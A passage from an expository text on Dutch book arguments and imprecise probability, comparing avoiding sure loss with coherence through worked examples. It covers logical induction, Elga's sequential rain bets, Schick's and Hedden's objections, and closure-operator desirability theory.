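We could rule out weak Dutch books by requiring the supremum to be positive for every combination that isn't always 0. A coherent agent would then have to give every possible event a positive lower probability. This would exclude the bettor at the urn and any agent that knows nothing about the outcome, and no agent could meet the requirement with uncountably many states. The definition of a lower prevision already contains a simpler remedy, because it commits the agent only to buying at prices below the lower prevision. If the agent buys the bets on $a$ and $b$ for 0.499 each,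 it gains 0.002 when either occurs.

### Limits on gambles and stakes

Limiting the number of gambles in a combination has little effect if one of them can be a bundle of several others. Pelessoni and Vicig's 2016 paper develops an example of Walley's with four outcomes, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. An agent pays 0.5 for a bet on $a$ together with one or two other outcomes, 1 for a bet on all four, and 0 for any other bet. These prices pass a coherence test limited to three gambles but fail when four are allowed. Buying "$a$ or $b$", "$a$ or $c$" and "$a$ or $d$" costs 1.50. If the agent also sold two bets on $a$ for 0, it would lose 0.50 whichever outcome occurred.

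Now suppose the agent also prices a bundle of the bets on "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ or $c$". The three-gamble test requires it to pay at least 1 for the bundle, because it will pay 0.5 for each part. But at any such price, three gambles (the bundle, the bet on "$a$ or $d$" and the bet on $a$) are enough to produce the loss of at least 0.50, so no price for the bundle passes the test. A limit of two gambles is weaker than full coherence even when the agent has priced every gamble, but Pelessoni and Vicig prove that a limit of three or more is then no weaker.

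A cap on total stakes limits how much an agent can lose but does not remove the sure loss. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses such a cap to measure incoherence. For precise prices and a total stake of at most 1, an opponent's largest guaranteed profit equals the distance from the agent's prices to the nearest coherent list, measured by the largest change to any one price. This result comes from earlier work. If the agent's three prices of 0.7 were precise, the nearest coherent list would have 2/3 for each bet, a change of 1/30. An opponent who divided a stake of 1 equally among the three bets would also earn 1/30.

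Restricting the stakes on individual gambles can remove a sure loss. When the football expert added a price of 0.4 for a bet on a loss to her rough judgements, she incurred a sure loss, but the combination that produced it used fractions of a unit of the other gambles. If an opponent could sell her only one whole unit of each gamble, no combination would guarantee her a loss.

### Limits on computing power

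An opponent who can make any trade may still be unable to find a profitable combination. The linear programs that check prices work well when there are few enough states to list. But if the gambles are bets on logical statements, each independent statement doubles the number of states, and 50 statements give more than a million billion. Checking full coherence is then NP-complete, as Dragonevskiy notes, so no known method is fast in every case.

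Dragonevskiy therefore grades prices by the opponents they can withstand. At level $k$, an opponent may combine bets on at most $k$ statements, linked by a rule of inference. For example, an opponent can combine bets on a statement and its negation at level 2, and on two premises and their conclusion at level 3. For any fixed $k$, a computer can check the prices in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some power of the number of statements. Dragonevskiy uses these levels to test language models.

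*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) limits the opponent's computing time and lets the betting continue forever. It studies how to reason about logical statements without knowing all their consequences. If the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7, then "$1+1=2$" logically implies that it is, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that $1+1=2$, even if it has never calculated the digit.

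"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as share prices. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. On each day $n$, the reasoner sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ for each sentence $\varphi$, at which it will both buy and sell shares. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process produces more theorems. An opponent, called a trader, is a strategy for choosing trades each day. The paper's criterion covers only traders whose trades for day $n$ can be computed in time polynomial in $n$.

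A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible profits grow without limit, so a single guaranteed profit is not enough. A loss or profit is possible if it occurs under some truth values that the theorems proved so far leave open. A reasoner that no permitted trader can exploit is a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main existence result, that for any deductive process, some computable sequence of prices satisfies this criterion.

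This definition guarantees coherence only in the limit. Suppose the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 0.9 every day. A trader can buy one share of each daily and gain 0.1 each time, so its profit grows without bound. A logical inductor's prices for the two must therefore approach a total of 1. But if they add up to 0.9 for a thousand days and to 1 from then on, this trader earns only 100, which doesn't count as exploitation. The criterion therefore permits incoherent prices on any given day. In the limit, the prices form a precise probability distribution because the reasoner must buy and sell at the same price.

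Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement by itself. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could meet it while being certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, as long as it corrected itself after running the program. The logical induction criterion prevents this from happening over and over. If the reasoner kept overpricing such pairs for one input after another, an efficient trader could keep selling them for unlimited profit. Logical inductors therefore learn many such patterns long before they can check the individual cases. But the theory gives only poor bounds on how long this takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

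The restriction to polynomial time is fairly arbitrary, according to the post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*. Even traders allowed exponential time can't exploit an ordinary logical inductor's prices if we look only at certain days, spaced further and further apart. The day numbers grow so quickly that the extra computation is still polynomial in them.

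*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the criterion as a way for an agent with limited computing power to adjust its confidence in a statement while it looks for a proof. The criterion protects against different opponents from those at Dragonevskiy's levels. A logical inductor may misprice a sentence and its negation today, and so fail at level 2. Conversely, prices that pass at levels 2 and 3 every day may contain the same four-statement mistake forever, and a polynomial-time trader that looks for this mistake can profit without limit.

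## Whether passing up a certain gain counts as being exploited

Opponents can't make a guaranteed profit from an agent whose prices avoid sure loss, but the agent may still do worse than it had to. The agent in the earlier example will pay up to 0.3 for a bet on $a$, 0.3 for a bet on $b$, and 0.5 for a bet on "$a$ or $b$". It will buy the two separate bets for 0.299 each, or 0.598 in total. If it means 0.5 as a maximum, it will refuse the combined bet at 0.55, even though that bet pays the same as the pair.

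| Purchase | $a$ or $b$ occurs | $c$ occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bets for 0.598 | 0.402 | −0.598 |
| Combined bet for 0.55 | 0.450 | −0.550 |

The combined bet is better by 0.048 in every state. The agent can overpay in this way by almost 0.1, the amount natural extension would add to its price for the combined bet.

### Compared with what?

Someone else can profit from the difference in price. Suppose a dealer sells the combined bet for 0.55. A middleman buys it, sells the agent the two separate bets for 0.598, and keeps 0.048 whatever happens. The agent has no sure loss, since it gains 0.402 if $a$ or $b$ occurs, even though the trade looks like exploitation. A coherent agent that would pay up to 0.6 for the combined bet might also buy from the middleman if it didn't know about the dealer. If it did know, it would buy from the dealer instead, whereas the incoherent agent would still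 refuse the dealer's price.

The agent has done badly compared with buying from the dealer, but not compared with doing nothing. In a survey of Dutch book arguments, the philosopher Alan Hájek reports a distinction by Patrick Maher that is relevant to which comparison matters. Maher argues that accepting a sure loss is not in itself irrational, but choosing a dominated act is, meaning an act that does worse in every state than some available alternative. A sure loss can be the best option, as in Hájek's example, where losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars.

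On Maher's view, accepting a Dutch book is a mistake because the agent could have declined all the bets and kept its money. The same reasoning condemns an agent that declines a set of bets when accepting them all would certainly have made it richer, since it too ends up with less than it could certainly have had. But someone who thinks exploitation means ending up poorer than before can treat the two cases differently, because the agent that turns down a certain gain still has everything it started with.

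### Books that guarantee a profit

Hájek calls a set of bets that guarantees the agent a profit a "Czech book", and points out that Czech books mirror Dutch books. Suppose an agent has precise prices of 0.3 for $a$, 0.3 for $b$ and 0.5 for "$a$ or $b$". One set of trades at these prices guarantees it a loss of 0.1, and the opposite trades guarantee it a gain of 0.1. The agent considers all these trades fair, so it should be as willing to make the profitable set as the losing one.

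In the classical argument, a possible sure loss is a reason to obey the laws of probability. But then a possible sure gain looks like an equally good reason to break them. Hájek addresses this by considering trades that the agent regards as fair or better than fair. An agent whose prices are probabilities never accepts a set of such trades that is certain to lose, but it can accept one that is certain to win. For example, if it prices red at 0.30 and yellow and blue at 0.35 each, it will buy all three bets at 0.30 each, for a certain gain of 0.10.

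An agent with separate buying and selling prices need not sell at its buying prices, so refusing a bet does not commit it to taking the other side. It can therefore avoid sure losses and still miss sure gains.

In Bradley's example, the extreme bettor at the urn will pay nothing for a bet on yellow or on blue. Someone offers her bets on yellow for 0.1, blue for 0.1 and red for 0.3. The three bets cost 0.5 and exactly one of them will pay 1, so buying all three guarantees a net gain of 0.5. But she would reject the yellow and blue bets if she considered each one separately. Bradley asks whether refusing guaranteed money isn't as irrational as accepting a guaranteed loss.

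He answers that she can accept all three bets as a set. The set does better than its complement whatever colour comes up, so she prefers it by Dominance, one of the conditions he keeps after rejecting Complementarity. Her buying prices for the separate bets add up to 0.3, less than the 0.5 they cost, but every distribution in her credal set gives the whole set an expected gain of exactly 0.5.

Coherence also rules out refusing the set, since it requires an agent to accept sure gains. An agent that only avoids sure loss may refuse it.

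If a stranger offers the bettor only the bet on yellow and then leaves, her refusing it is not odd. The difficult case is when the offers arrive separately but she knows they are all coming.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, builds an argument against imprecise probabilities on such a case. An agent that values money linearly will hear two offers, one immediately after the other:

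| Bet | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Against rain | −10 | 15 |
| On rain | 15 | −10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The agent first accepts or refuses the bet against rain, then accepts or refuses the bet on rain. It knows beforehand that it will be offered both bets, and its opinion about the rain will not change in between. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one of the bets. It needn't accept both, because an agent that is nearly certain of rain expects to gain more from the bet on rain alone. But an agent that refuses both ends up 5 poorer than if it had accepted both, whether or not it rains.

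An agent with a precise probability $p$ of rain satisfies the premise easily. The expected gains are

$$\text{against rain: } 15-25p, \qquad \text{on rain: } 25p-10.$$

It refuses the bet against rain only if $p$ is at least 0.6, and the bet on rain only if $p$ is at most 0.4, so it cannot refuse both.

Now suppose the agent's probability of rain is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected gain then ranges from −5 to 12.5 on the bet against rain, and from −7.5 to 10 on the bet on rain. Each bet costs 10 and returns 25 if it wins, a price of 0.4 per unit of return. This is above the agent's buying prices of 0.1 for rain and 0.2 for no rain, so the agent is not committed to taking either bet.

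Elga notes that such a pair of bets exists for every agent with an imprecise probability. If an event has lower probability $\ell$ and upper probability $u$, someone can offer the agent a bet on it for slightly more than $\ell$ and a bet against it for slightly more than $1-u$. Together the bets cost slightly more than $1-(u-\ell)$ and always return 1, so the agent may miss a certain gain of almost $u-\ell$. In the example, $u-\ell$ is 0.7, so at Elga's stakes the agent could miss almost 17.50.

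### Rules for choosing

Elga supports the premise only by asking the reader to imagine an agent that cares about nothing but money, knows in advance that it will be offered both bets, and still refuses both. He asks the reader to agree that this agent is not perfectly rational. He spends most of the paper arguing that no acceptable rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities can prevent an agent from refusing both bets.

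Permissive rules make both bets optional, so the agent may refuse both. The midpoint rule prevents this by requiring the agent to bet as though its probability were the middle of its interval, here 0.45. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having an interval. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. If this evidence is too vague to fix an exact probability that the next object is toothpaste, it would be strange for the same evidence to fix the value of a ticket that pays 100 dollars for toothpaste at exactly 45 dollars.

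Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, adds that the midpoint rule is worse than he had claimed, because it can produce a sure loss. For the football expert's bets on a win, a draw and a loss, the midpoints between her buying and selling prices are 5/12, 3/8 and 1/6, which add up to 23/24. If she used them as precise prices, she would sell all three bets for a total of 23/24 and have to pay out 1.

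The other rules that Elga considers connect the two choices:

- **Narrowing:** refusing the bet against rain narrows the agent's interval to between 0.6 and 0.8, so it then accepts the bet on rain. Elga objects that this changes the agent's opinion without any new evidence. Someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.
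- **Planning:** an agent that refuses the bet against rain must also plan to accept the bet on rain, and then carry out the plan.
- **Judging sequences:** each refusal is rational by itself, but the sequence of two refusals is not.

Elga argues against planning and judging sequences with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused the bet against rain and is now offered the bet on rain. In the other, the bet on rain is the only one she ever hears about. Her opinions and the results of accepting or refusing are the same in both situations. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept in one and leave her free to refuse in the other. If she doesn't mind breaking a plan, he sees no reason for a rule against it. He acknowledges that resolute choice theorists disagree, because they hold that a rational agent must sometimes keep to a plan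 even when doing so no longer serves its desires.

### Looking ahead

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, questions Elga's premise. Accepting both bets dominates refusing both, but the agent never chooses between these two options. When it hears the first offer, it can accept or refuse the bet against rain, and either way the bet on rain is still to come. If it refuses, its next choice is between the bet on rain alone and no bet. The ordinary prohibition on choosing a dominated option therefore does not imply the premise. Rationality also cannot require an agent to be able to commit to both choices in advance, since this ability depends on what options it has.

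Chandler also observes that an agent told about the second offer should take it into account when evaluating the first. This makes a large difference under the rule called Γ-maximin, by which an agent chooses the option with the highest minimum expected payoff over its credal set. Judged separately, the bets have minimum expected payoffs of −5 and −7.5, and the agent would refuse both. But suppose it works backwards from the second offer:

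1. If it has refused the bet against rain, the bet on rain has a minimum expected payoff of −7.5. It will refuse this bet too and end up with 0.
2. If it has accepted the bet against rain, adding the bet on rain gives it 5 for certain. Keeping only the first bet would have a minimum expected payoff of −5, so it will accept the second.
3. Its first choice is therefore between 0 and 5, and it accepts the bet against rain.

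The agent gets the certain gain without changing its opinion or making a plan. Sally's case is no objection either, because under this rule she refuses the bet on rain in both of Elga's situations. She would treat the bet differently only if she already held the bet against rain, in which case accepting it would have different consequences.

Chandler proves that an agent using Γ-maximin always accepts at least one of the two bets if it knows its own opinions, expects to choose rationally, expects its opinion about the rain not to change, and remembers its first choice. Adding these assumptions gives a weaker version of Elga's principle, and Chandler argues that Elga has given no reason to prefer the stronger one.

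Elga had listed a version of this rule, proposed by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, among those that often permit an agent to refuse both bets. He corrected that passage in his errata. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend maximising minimum expected utility against Elga's objection. Teddy Seidenfeld has also criticised the rule, because it can give free information a negative value.

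Looking ahead doesn't help under every rule:

| Rule | An option is permitted if | May the agent refuse both bets in turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | its lowest expected payoff is at least as high as that of every alternative | No |
| Γ-maximax | its highest expected payoff is at least as high as that of every alternative | No |
| E-admissibility | it is best according to some distribution in the credal set | Yes |
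| Maximality | for each alternative, some distribution makes it at least as good | Yes |
| Interval dominance | its highest expected payoff is at least as high as the lowest of every alternative | Yes |

Chandler leaves the case of Γ-maximax open, but reasoning backwards shows that an agent using this rule won't refuse both bets. If its highest probability of rain is above 0.4, the highest expected payoff of the bet on rain is positive, so an agent that has refused the first bet will accept the second. If that probability is 0.4 or less, the agent will accept the first bet, because accepting it has an expected payoff of at least 5 and refusing it has one of at most 0.

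For E-admissibility, Chandler uses a credal set containing one distribution on which rain is certain and another on which it is impossible. Accepting the second bet, which is on rain, is best on the first distribution and refusing it is best on the other, so the agent may do either. Suppose the agent therefore expects to accept the second bet with probability 0.5, whether or not it accepts the first. If rain is certain, refusing the first bet has an expected payoff of 7.5 and accepting it has one of −2.5, so the agent may refuse it. The agent may then refuse the second bet too, because it would lose 10 on the other distribution.

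The agent has followed a different distribution at each step. According to Elga, Levi knew that his theory permits this and accepted it. Levi thought that requiring the same distribution throughout would impose "an excessive rigidity" on judgements of probability.

Sarah Moss offers a reply that depends less on the choice of rule. She compares an agent with an imprecise opinion to someone in a moral dilemma. When it acts, the agent may identify with one distribution in its credal set without discarding the others. Suppose it refuses the bet against rain while identifying with a distribution that makes rain 70% probable. If it still identifies with that distribution at the second offer, it will accept the bet on rain, which has an expected gain of 7.5. Unlike narrowing, identifying with a distribution does not make the agent more confident of rain. But the agent might identify with a different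 distribution at the second offer and refuse both bets. Whether that is irrational depends on whether someone in a dilemma may change their mind halfway through.

Bradley and Katie Steele agree with Elga that the important question is whether an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of choices. They argue that it can, and that Elga relies on principles of rationality that are too strong.

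Wheeler accepts that a rational agent with separate buying and selling prices must avoid sure loss but is "permitted to forgo a sure gain". This permission applies only when the alternative to the gain is doing nothing. If a gamble dominates the combination of gambles offered as its alternative, the theory allows the agent to take the dominating gamble, even at a price between the agent's buying and selling prices for it.

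A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, endorses Elga's conclusion. It dismisses an argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another, on the grounds that the argument relies on imprecise probabilities.

### One offer or two

Which agents may turn down Elga's bets depends on how the bets are presented. The table covers agents that accept an offer only when their prices or the rules of coherence require them to.

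| Agent | Both bets as one package | One bet after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids sure loss but is incoherent | May refuse | May refuse both |
| Coherent, with imprecise prices | Must accept | May refuse both |
| Coherent, with precise prices | Must accept | Must accept at least one |

The package is simply a payment of 5. Every coherent agent accepts it, and so does every decision rule that Chandler considers.

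Much the same is true if both bets are offered at once and the agent may take either, both or neither. Taking both dominates taking neither, so an agent that respects dominance rules out taking neither, but it may still have several reasonable choices. Suppose its probability of rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Taking only the bet against rain is best for probabilities below 0.4, taking only the bet on rain is best above 0.6, and taking both is best in between. E-admissibility allows all three because each is best for some probability in the range.

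When the bets arrive in turn, coherence does not prevent an agent from passing up a certain gain. The agent's prices of 0.1 and 0.8 for rain are coherent, and they permit it to refuse each bet. If Elga is right that refusing both is irrational, and an agent must judge each offer by its prices alone, then any gap between buying and selling prices is irrational, because someone can always find a pair of bets that fits inside it. The sequential argument therefore cannot justify going beyond avoiding sure loss to require coherence without also requiring precise prices. Chandler's result avoids this conclusion, since an agent that looks ahead can keep the gap and still take the gain, but it relies on a rule for making choices, which is not part of coherence.

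Money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences also involve sequences of trades, but in those arguments the agent ends up with something worse than it had at the start, whereas Elga's agent ends up where it began.

The case of a single package gives a defender of coherence a better argument, though it doesn't establish the whole condition. Suppose the agent with prices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 also accepts every sure gain. It will then take Elga's package. If it already holds the separate bets on $a$ and $b$, for which it paid 0.598, it will also exchange them for the combined bet and a refund of 0.048, because the exchange is a sure gain. Yet it can still refuse to buy the combined bet for 0.55 when the only alternative is to do nothing. That refusal doesn't pass up a certain gain, because the agent would lose 0.55 on the bet if $c$ occurred.

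An objection to turning down free money is not enough to show that this refusal is a mistake. The agent prefers the combined bet at 0.55 to the two separate bets at 0.598. If it also prefers those two bets to doing nothing, transitivity requires it to prefer the combined bet to doing nothing. But the agent has said only that it would buy each of the two bets on its own. We apply the combination principle when we conclude that it should also be willing to buy both together.

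## Whether bets acceptable one by one must be acceptable together

An agent may take one bet and refuse a second copy of it. Suppose an agent with 100 euros judges gambles by the expected logarithm of its wealth, so each further euro matters less to it than the last. A gamble on a fair coin is acceptable if its two possible final wealths multiply to more than 100 × 100, or 10,000. The agent will take a bet that wins 30 euros on heads and loses 20 on tails, because 130 × 80 is 10,400. It won't take two such bets on the same toss, because 160 × 60 is 9,600.

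This agent would pay up to 21.92 euros for a ticket that pays 50 euros on heads, but only 38.20 euros for two tickets. Its prices in euros are incoherent, since two purchases at 21.92 imply a price of 43.84 for the pair, but they still avoid sure loss. An agent that values extra money less and less never accepts a gamble with a negative expected payoff in money, so the gambles it accepts can't add up to a certain loss.

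Walley's theory avoids the problem by measuring payoffs in utility, but a linear scale is not enough to justify the combination principle. An optimistic bettor at the urn might accept any bet with a positive expected payoff under at least one distribution in her credal set. She will buy a bet on yellow for 0.60 and a bet on blue for 0.60, because either colour might have a probability of 0.70. Together the bets cost 1.20 and never pay more than 1, so she has good reason to refuse the pair even though her utility is linear.

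### Schick's objection

Dutch book arguments assume that a set of bets is worth the sum of what the bets are worth separately. Halpern's Package condition is one version of this assumption. In his 1986 paper "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps", Frederic Schick objects that an agent may value a bet differently once it holds others. After buying the bet on yellow, the optimistic bettor can compare keeping it alone with adding the bet on blue. The single bet has an expected gain of up to 0.10, while the pair has an expected loss of 0.50 under every distribution in her credal set. She declines the second bet, so the opponent has no Dutch book.

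Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, traces the objection to Henry Kyburg in 1978. Armendt thinks the Dutch book argument has more value than most of its critics allow, but doesn't claim that everyone must accept its conclusion.

Buying a bet can also change what the agent believes. Schwarz (2018), in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, gives the example of a bet that the agent will buy no bets today. A Dutch book made up of several trades therefore needs the further assumption that buying the first bet doesn't change the expected utility of the second.

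Schick's defence works only for an agent that can reconsider after each trade. If the optimistic bettor has posted her prices as standing offers, an opponent can sell her both bets at once, and she loses at least 0.20. She then has a reason to avoid sure loss even if she rejects the combination principle, but no similar reason to be coherent.

### Hedden's objection and Pettigrew's reply

Schick grants that the agent would accept each bet in the book if it were the only one, but Brian Hedden questioned this in 2013. Dutch book arguments for precise probabilities assume that an agent's credence, or degree of belief, in a proposition is also the agent's price for a bet on it. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, calls this assumption Ramsey's Thesis. Hedden thinks agents should instead choose the option that has the highest expected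 utility by their own credences, even if those credences are incoherent.

The two rules disagree when an agent's credences in a proposition and its negation do not add up to 1. Pettigrew's example is Cináed, who has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.2 that it will not. According to Ramsey's Thesis, he must be willing to sell a bet that pays £100 on rain for £65. But his expected utility for the sale is

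$$0.6\times(-35)+0.2\times 65=-8,$$

and refusing has an expected utility of 0, so Hedden's rule tells him to refuse. More generally, buying a bet that pays 1 on $A$ for $x$ has a positive expected utility exactly when

$$x<\frac{c(A)}{c(A)+c(\text{not-}A)},$$

where $c$ stands for the agent's credences. Cináed's prices are therefore 0.75 for rain and 0.25 for no rain, which add up to 1. An opponent who trusted Ramsey's Thesis would try to buy the bet on rain for £65 and a similar bet on no rain for £22. One of them would pay £100, for a certain profit of £13. Cináed turns down both offers, because the second sale also has a negative expected utility, of −2.4.

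Hedden also describes credences that violate the laws of probability more thoroughly and still allow no Dutch book. There are three possible worlds, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. The agent has a credence of 0.7 in $w_1$, 0.8 in "$w_1$ or $w_2$", 0.8 in "$w_1$ or $w_3$", 0.9 in "$w_1$, $w_2$ or $w_3$", and 0 in everything else. Every proposition that is true in $w_1$ therefore has a positive credence, and its negation has a credence of 0. If a bet loses money in $w_1$, the agent gives no weight to what the bet might win in the other worlds, so it refuses the bet. Since none of the bets it accepts lose money in $w_1$, no set of them can lose money in every world.

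In one of his two replies, Pettigrew says that an incoherent agent may follow either rule, and that credences are irrational if they even permit a series of choices that is certain to leave the agent worse off. He supports this by showing that expected utility calculations can give contradictory results when credences are incoherent. Suppose Cináed has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but only 0.2 in each of "rain and wind" and "rain without wind", and 0.3 in each of the two dry possibilities. He must pay £4 for one of two bets, one that pays £10 if it rains and one that pays £10 if it doesn't. The bet on rain has an expected utility of 2 and the bet against it 0 if we use his credences in rain and no rain, but these values are reversed if we use his credences in the four finer possibilities. Hedden answers that this is an objection to the credences, not to the expected utility rule.

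Pettigrew's other reply accepts Hedden's rule and dispenses with Dutch books. He gives Hedden's agent a single choice between two options:

| Option | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

Option A is better in every world, but the agent chooses B. Schick's objection doesn't apply, because the agent makes only one choice, so there are no separate values to add up.

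Pettigrew proves that expected utility always ranks a dominating option above the one it dominates exactly when the credences are probabilities multiplied by some constant between 0 and 1. Cináed's 0.6 and 0.2 may pass this test, since they are 0.8 times the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. To rule out such cases, Pettigrew argues that Ramsey's Thesis is right when an agent has a positive credence in a proposition and none in its negation. If Dima has a credence of 0.01 in rain and 0 in no rain, maximising expected utility would lead her to pay £99 for a £100 bet on rain, which seems absurd. If an agent has a credence of 0.8 in a proposition that is certain to be true, Ramsey's Thesis requires them to sell a guaranteed £100 for £80.

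The example with options A and B depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Pettigrew evaluates A using the credences in $w_1$ and "$w_2$ or $w_3$", and B using the credences in "$w_1$ or $w_2$" and $w_3$. If the agent evaluated both options world by world, A would get 54.6 and B 51.8, and the agent would choose correctly. A defender of Hedden could require agents to evaluate options this way, but this would make the agent's credence in "$w_1$ or $w_2$" irrelevant to its choices.

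### Christensen on defective beliefs

In practice, nobody faces an opponent who knows all their credences and can compel them to bet. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, therefore treats a Dutch book as a sign of a defect in the agent's beliefs, whether or not it threatens the agent's money.

Ramsey and de Finetti defined degrees of belief by preferences among bets, so for them incoherent beliefs were inconsistent preferences. Christensen rejects this definition. He imagines an agent that has beliefs about the world but no preferences. If the agent thought $P$ more likely than "$P$ or $Q$", its beliefs would be defective even though it had no inconsistent preferences.

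In Christensen's own version, beliefs justify bets. Other things being equal, a degree of belief of 2/3 "sanctions" a bet at odds of 2 to 1 as fair, though the believer needn't take it, since they may dislike risk or value money unevenly. If someone can work out how to use a set of odds to guarantee a loss, without knowing any facts about the world, something is wrong with the odds. If one set of beliefs sanctions all those odds, something is wrong with the beliefs too. Christensen offers this as intuitive support for the laws of probability, not as a proof.

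This answers part of Schick's objection, because an agent's reluctance to hold a second bet no longer matters. But the argument still assumes that a set of fair bets is fair as a whole. Hedden can also reply that 0.75 is a fair price for a bet on rain if the agent's credence is 0.6 in rain and only 0.2 in no rain.

Christensen's reading also affects the choice between avoiding sure loss and coherence. If what matters is the danger of losing money, the two conditions are very different, because only a sure loss is dangerous. If a sure loss is only evidence of a defect in the agent's judgements, other defects might produce no loss. Walley identifies one in his argument from implied commitments. An agent whose judgements support paying 0.6 for a pair of bets, but not for a single bet with the same payoffs, evaluates the same prospect in two ways. Christensen is looking for this kind of fault,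 but we can find it here only by assuming that judgements about single bets extend to the pair.

### Replacing the rule for combining gambles

A formal theory can leave open how acceptable gambles combine. Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear desirability theory*, keep the requirements to accept gambles that might win and cannot lose, and to refuse gambles that cannot win. They replace the scaling and combination axioms with a closure operator $\kappa$, a rule that takes any set of acceptable gambles and returns everything the set implies. The rule must satisfy three conditions:

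1. It keeps the gambles it started with: $\mathcal{D}\subseteq\kappa(\mathcal{D})$.
2. Accepting more gambles never implies less: if $\mathcal{D}\subseteq\mathcal{D}'$, then $\kappa(\mathcal{D})\subseteq\kappa(\mathcal{D}')$.
3. Applying it twice adds nothing new: $\kappa(\kappa(\mathcal{D}))=\kappa(\mathcal{D})$.

They also require dominance, which means an agent that accepts a gamble must also accept any other that does at least as well in every state. Payoffs can now be in money.

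For the agent with 100 euros, a suitable rule converts payoffs into utility, adds them and converts the totals back. Applied to two copies of the agent's coin bet, the rule implies a gamble that wins 69 or loses 36, since 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The agent accepts that gamble. The rule doesn't imply the simple sum, which wins 60 or loses 40. By this standard, the agent's prices of 21.92 for one ticket and 38.20 for two are coherent.

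Avoiding sure loss and coherence can still be defined, but both now depend on the rule. An agent avoids sure loss if its prices, under the rule, don't commit it to any gamble that loses at least a fixed positive amount in every state. It is coherent if its prices also don't imply a higher price for any gamble than the one it gave. Miranda and Zaffalon compare four rules, all of which include dominance here. The table applies them to two earlier examples. The first has a price of 0.7 for each bet on two of the three outcomes, and the second has prices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 for $a$, $b$ and "$a$ or $b$".

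| What the agent may do with acceptable gambles | Do the 0.7 prices avoid sure loss? | Are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| Add and scale them | No | No |
| Add them | No | No |
| Scale them | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | Yes | Yes |

Without the rule that acceptable bets can be added together, an agent avoids sure loss as long as it pays no more for any gamble than the gamble's highest payoff. Avoiding sure loss is still weaker than full coherence, even under the weakest rule. For example, an agent that pays 0.3 for a bet on $a$ but only 0.1 for a bet on "$a$ or $b$" avoids sure loss. But the second bet always pays at least as much as the first, so dominance alone implies a price of at least 0.3 for it. Convex previsions, which allow for the difficulty of selling large amounts, correspond to none of these four rules because they permit mixtures of gambles but not free scaling.

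Changing the definition still does not stop opponents from combining bets. Someone who sells the agent all three 0.7 bets makes a certain profit of 0.1. Miranda and Zaffalon give a worse example, with two states and an agent that accepts the gambles $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-2)$ and may scale gambles but not add them. The agent will then pay up to 1/2 for $(-2,3)$ and up to 4/3 for $(3,-2)$, so it pays almost 11/6 for two gambles that together always return exactly 1. Its selling price for $(-2,3)$ is −1/3, so it would pay almost 1/3 to get rid of this gamble and almost 1/2 to get it.

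Such numbers make little sense as buying and selling prices. Miranda and Zaffalon therefore consider only agents for which no two acceptable gambles add up to a fixed loss. This restores a small part of the combination principle, enough to keep buying prices from exceeding selling prices. It doesn't exclude the 0.7 prices, because they produce a sure loss only when three bets are combined.

The theory also loses the standard link between prices and probabilities, in which precise prices that avoid sure loss are the expectations of a probability distribution. A coherent agent can have a precise price of 0 for $(-2,1)$ and −0.5 for $(-1,0.5)$, so it values the gamble less when the stakes are halved. No distribution fits all this agent's prices, and its credal set is empty. Miranda and Zaffalon do not see this as a problem, because credal sets no longer play a central role in the theory. If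 the agent accepts the sum of any two gambles it accepts, its credal set cannot be empty.

### Measuring incoherence

Real agents rarely meet either condition perfectly, so it is useful to know how far they fall short. The size of a sure loss is a poor measure by itself, because doubling the stakes doubles it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divide the loss by the amount that one of the parties has to set aside to cover its bets. In *Measures of incoherence* (2002), they add a neutral viewpoint. For precise prices $P(f_i)$, a neutral version for bets on events divides by the total stake:

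$$\max_{s}\ \frac{-\sup_{\omega}\sum_i s_i\,[f_i(\omega)-P(f_i)]}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

The stakes $s_i$ may be positive or negative, but not all zero. If no choice of stakes gives a sure loss, the agent's degree of incoherence is 0.

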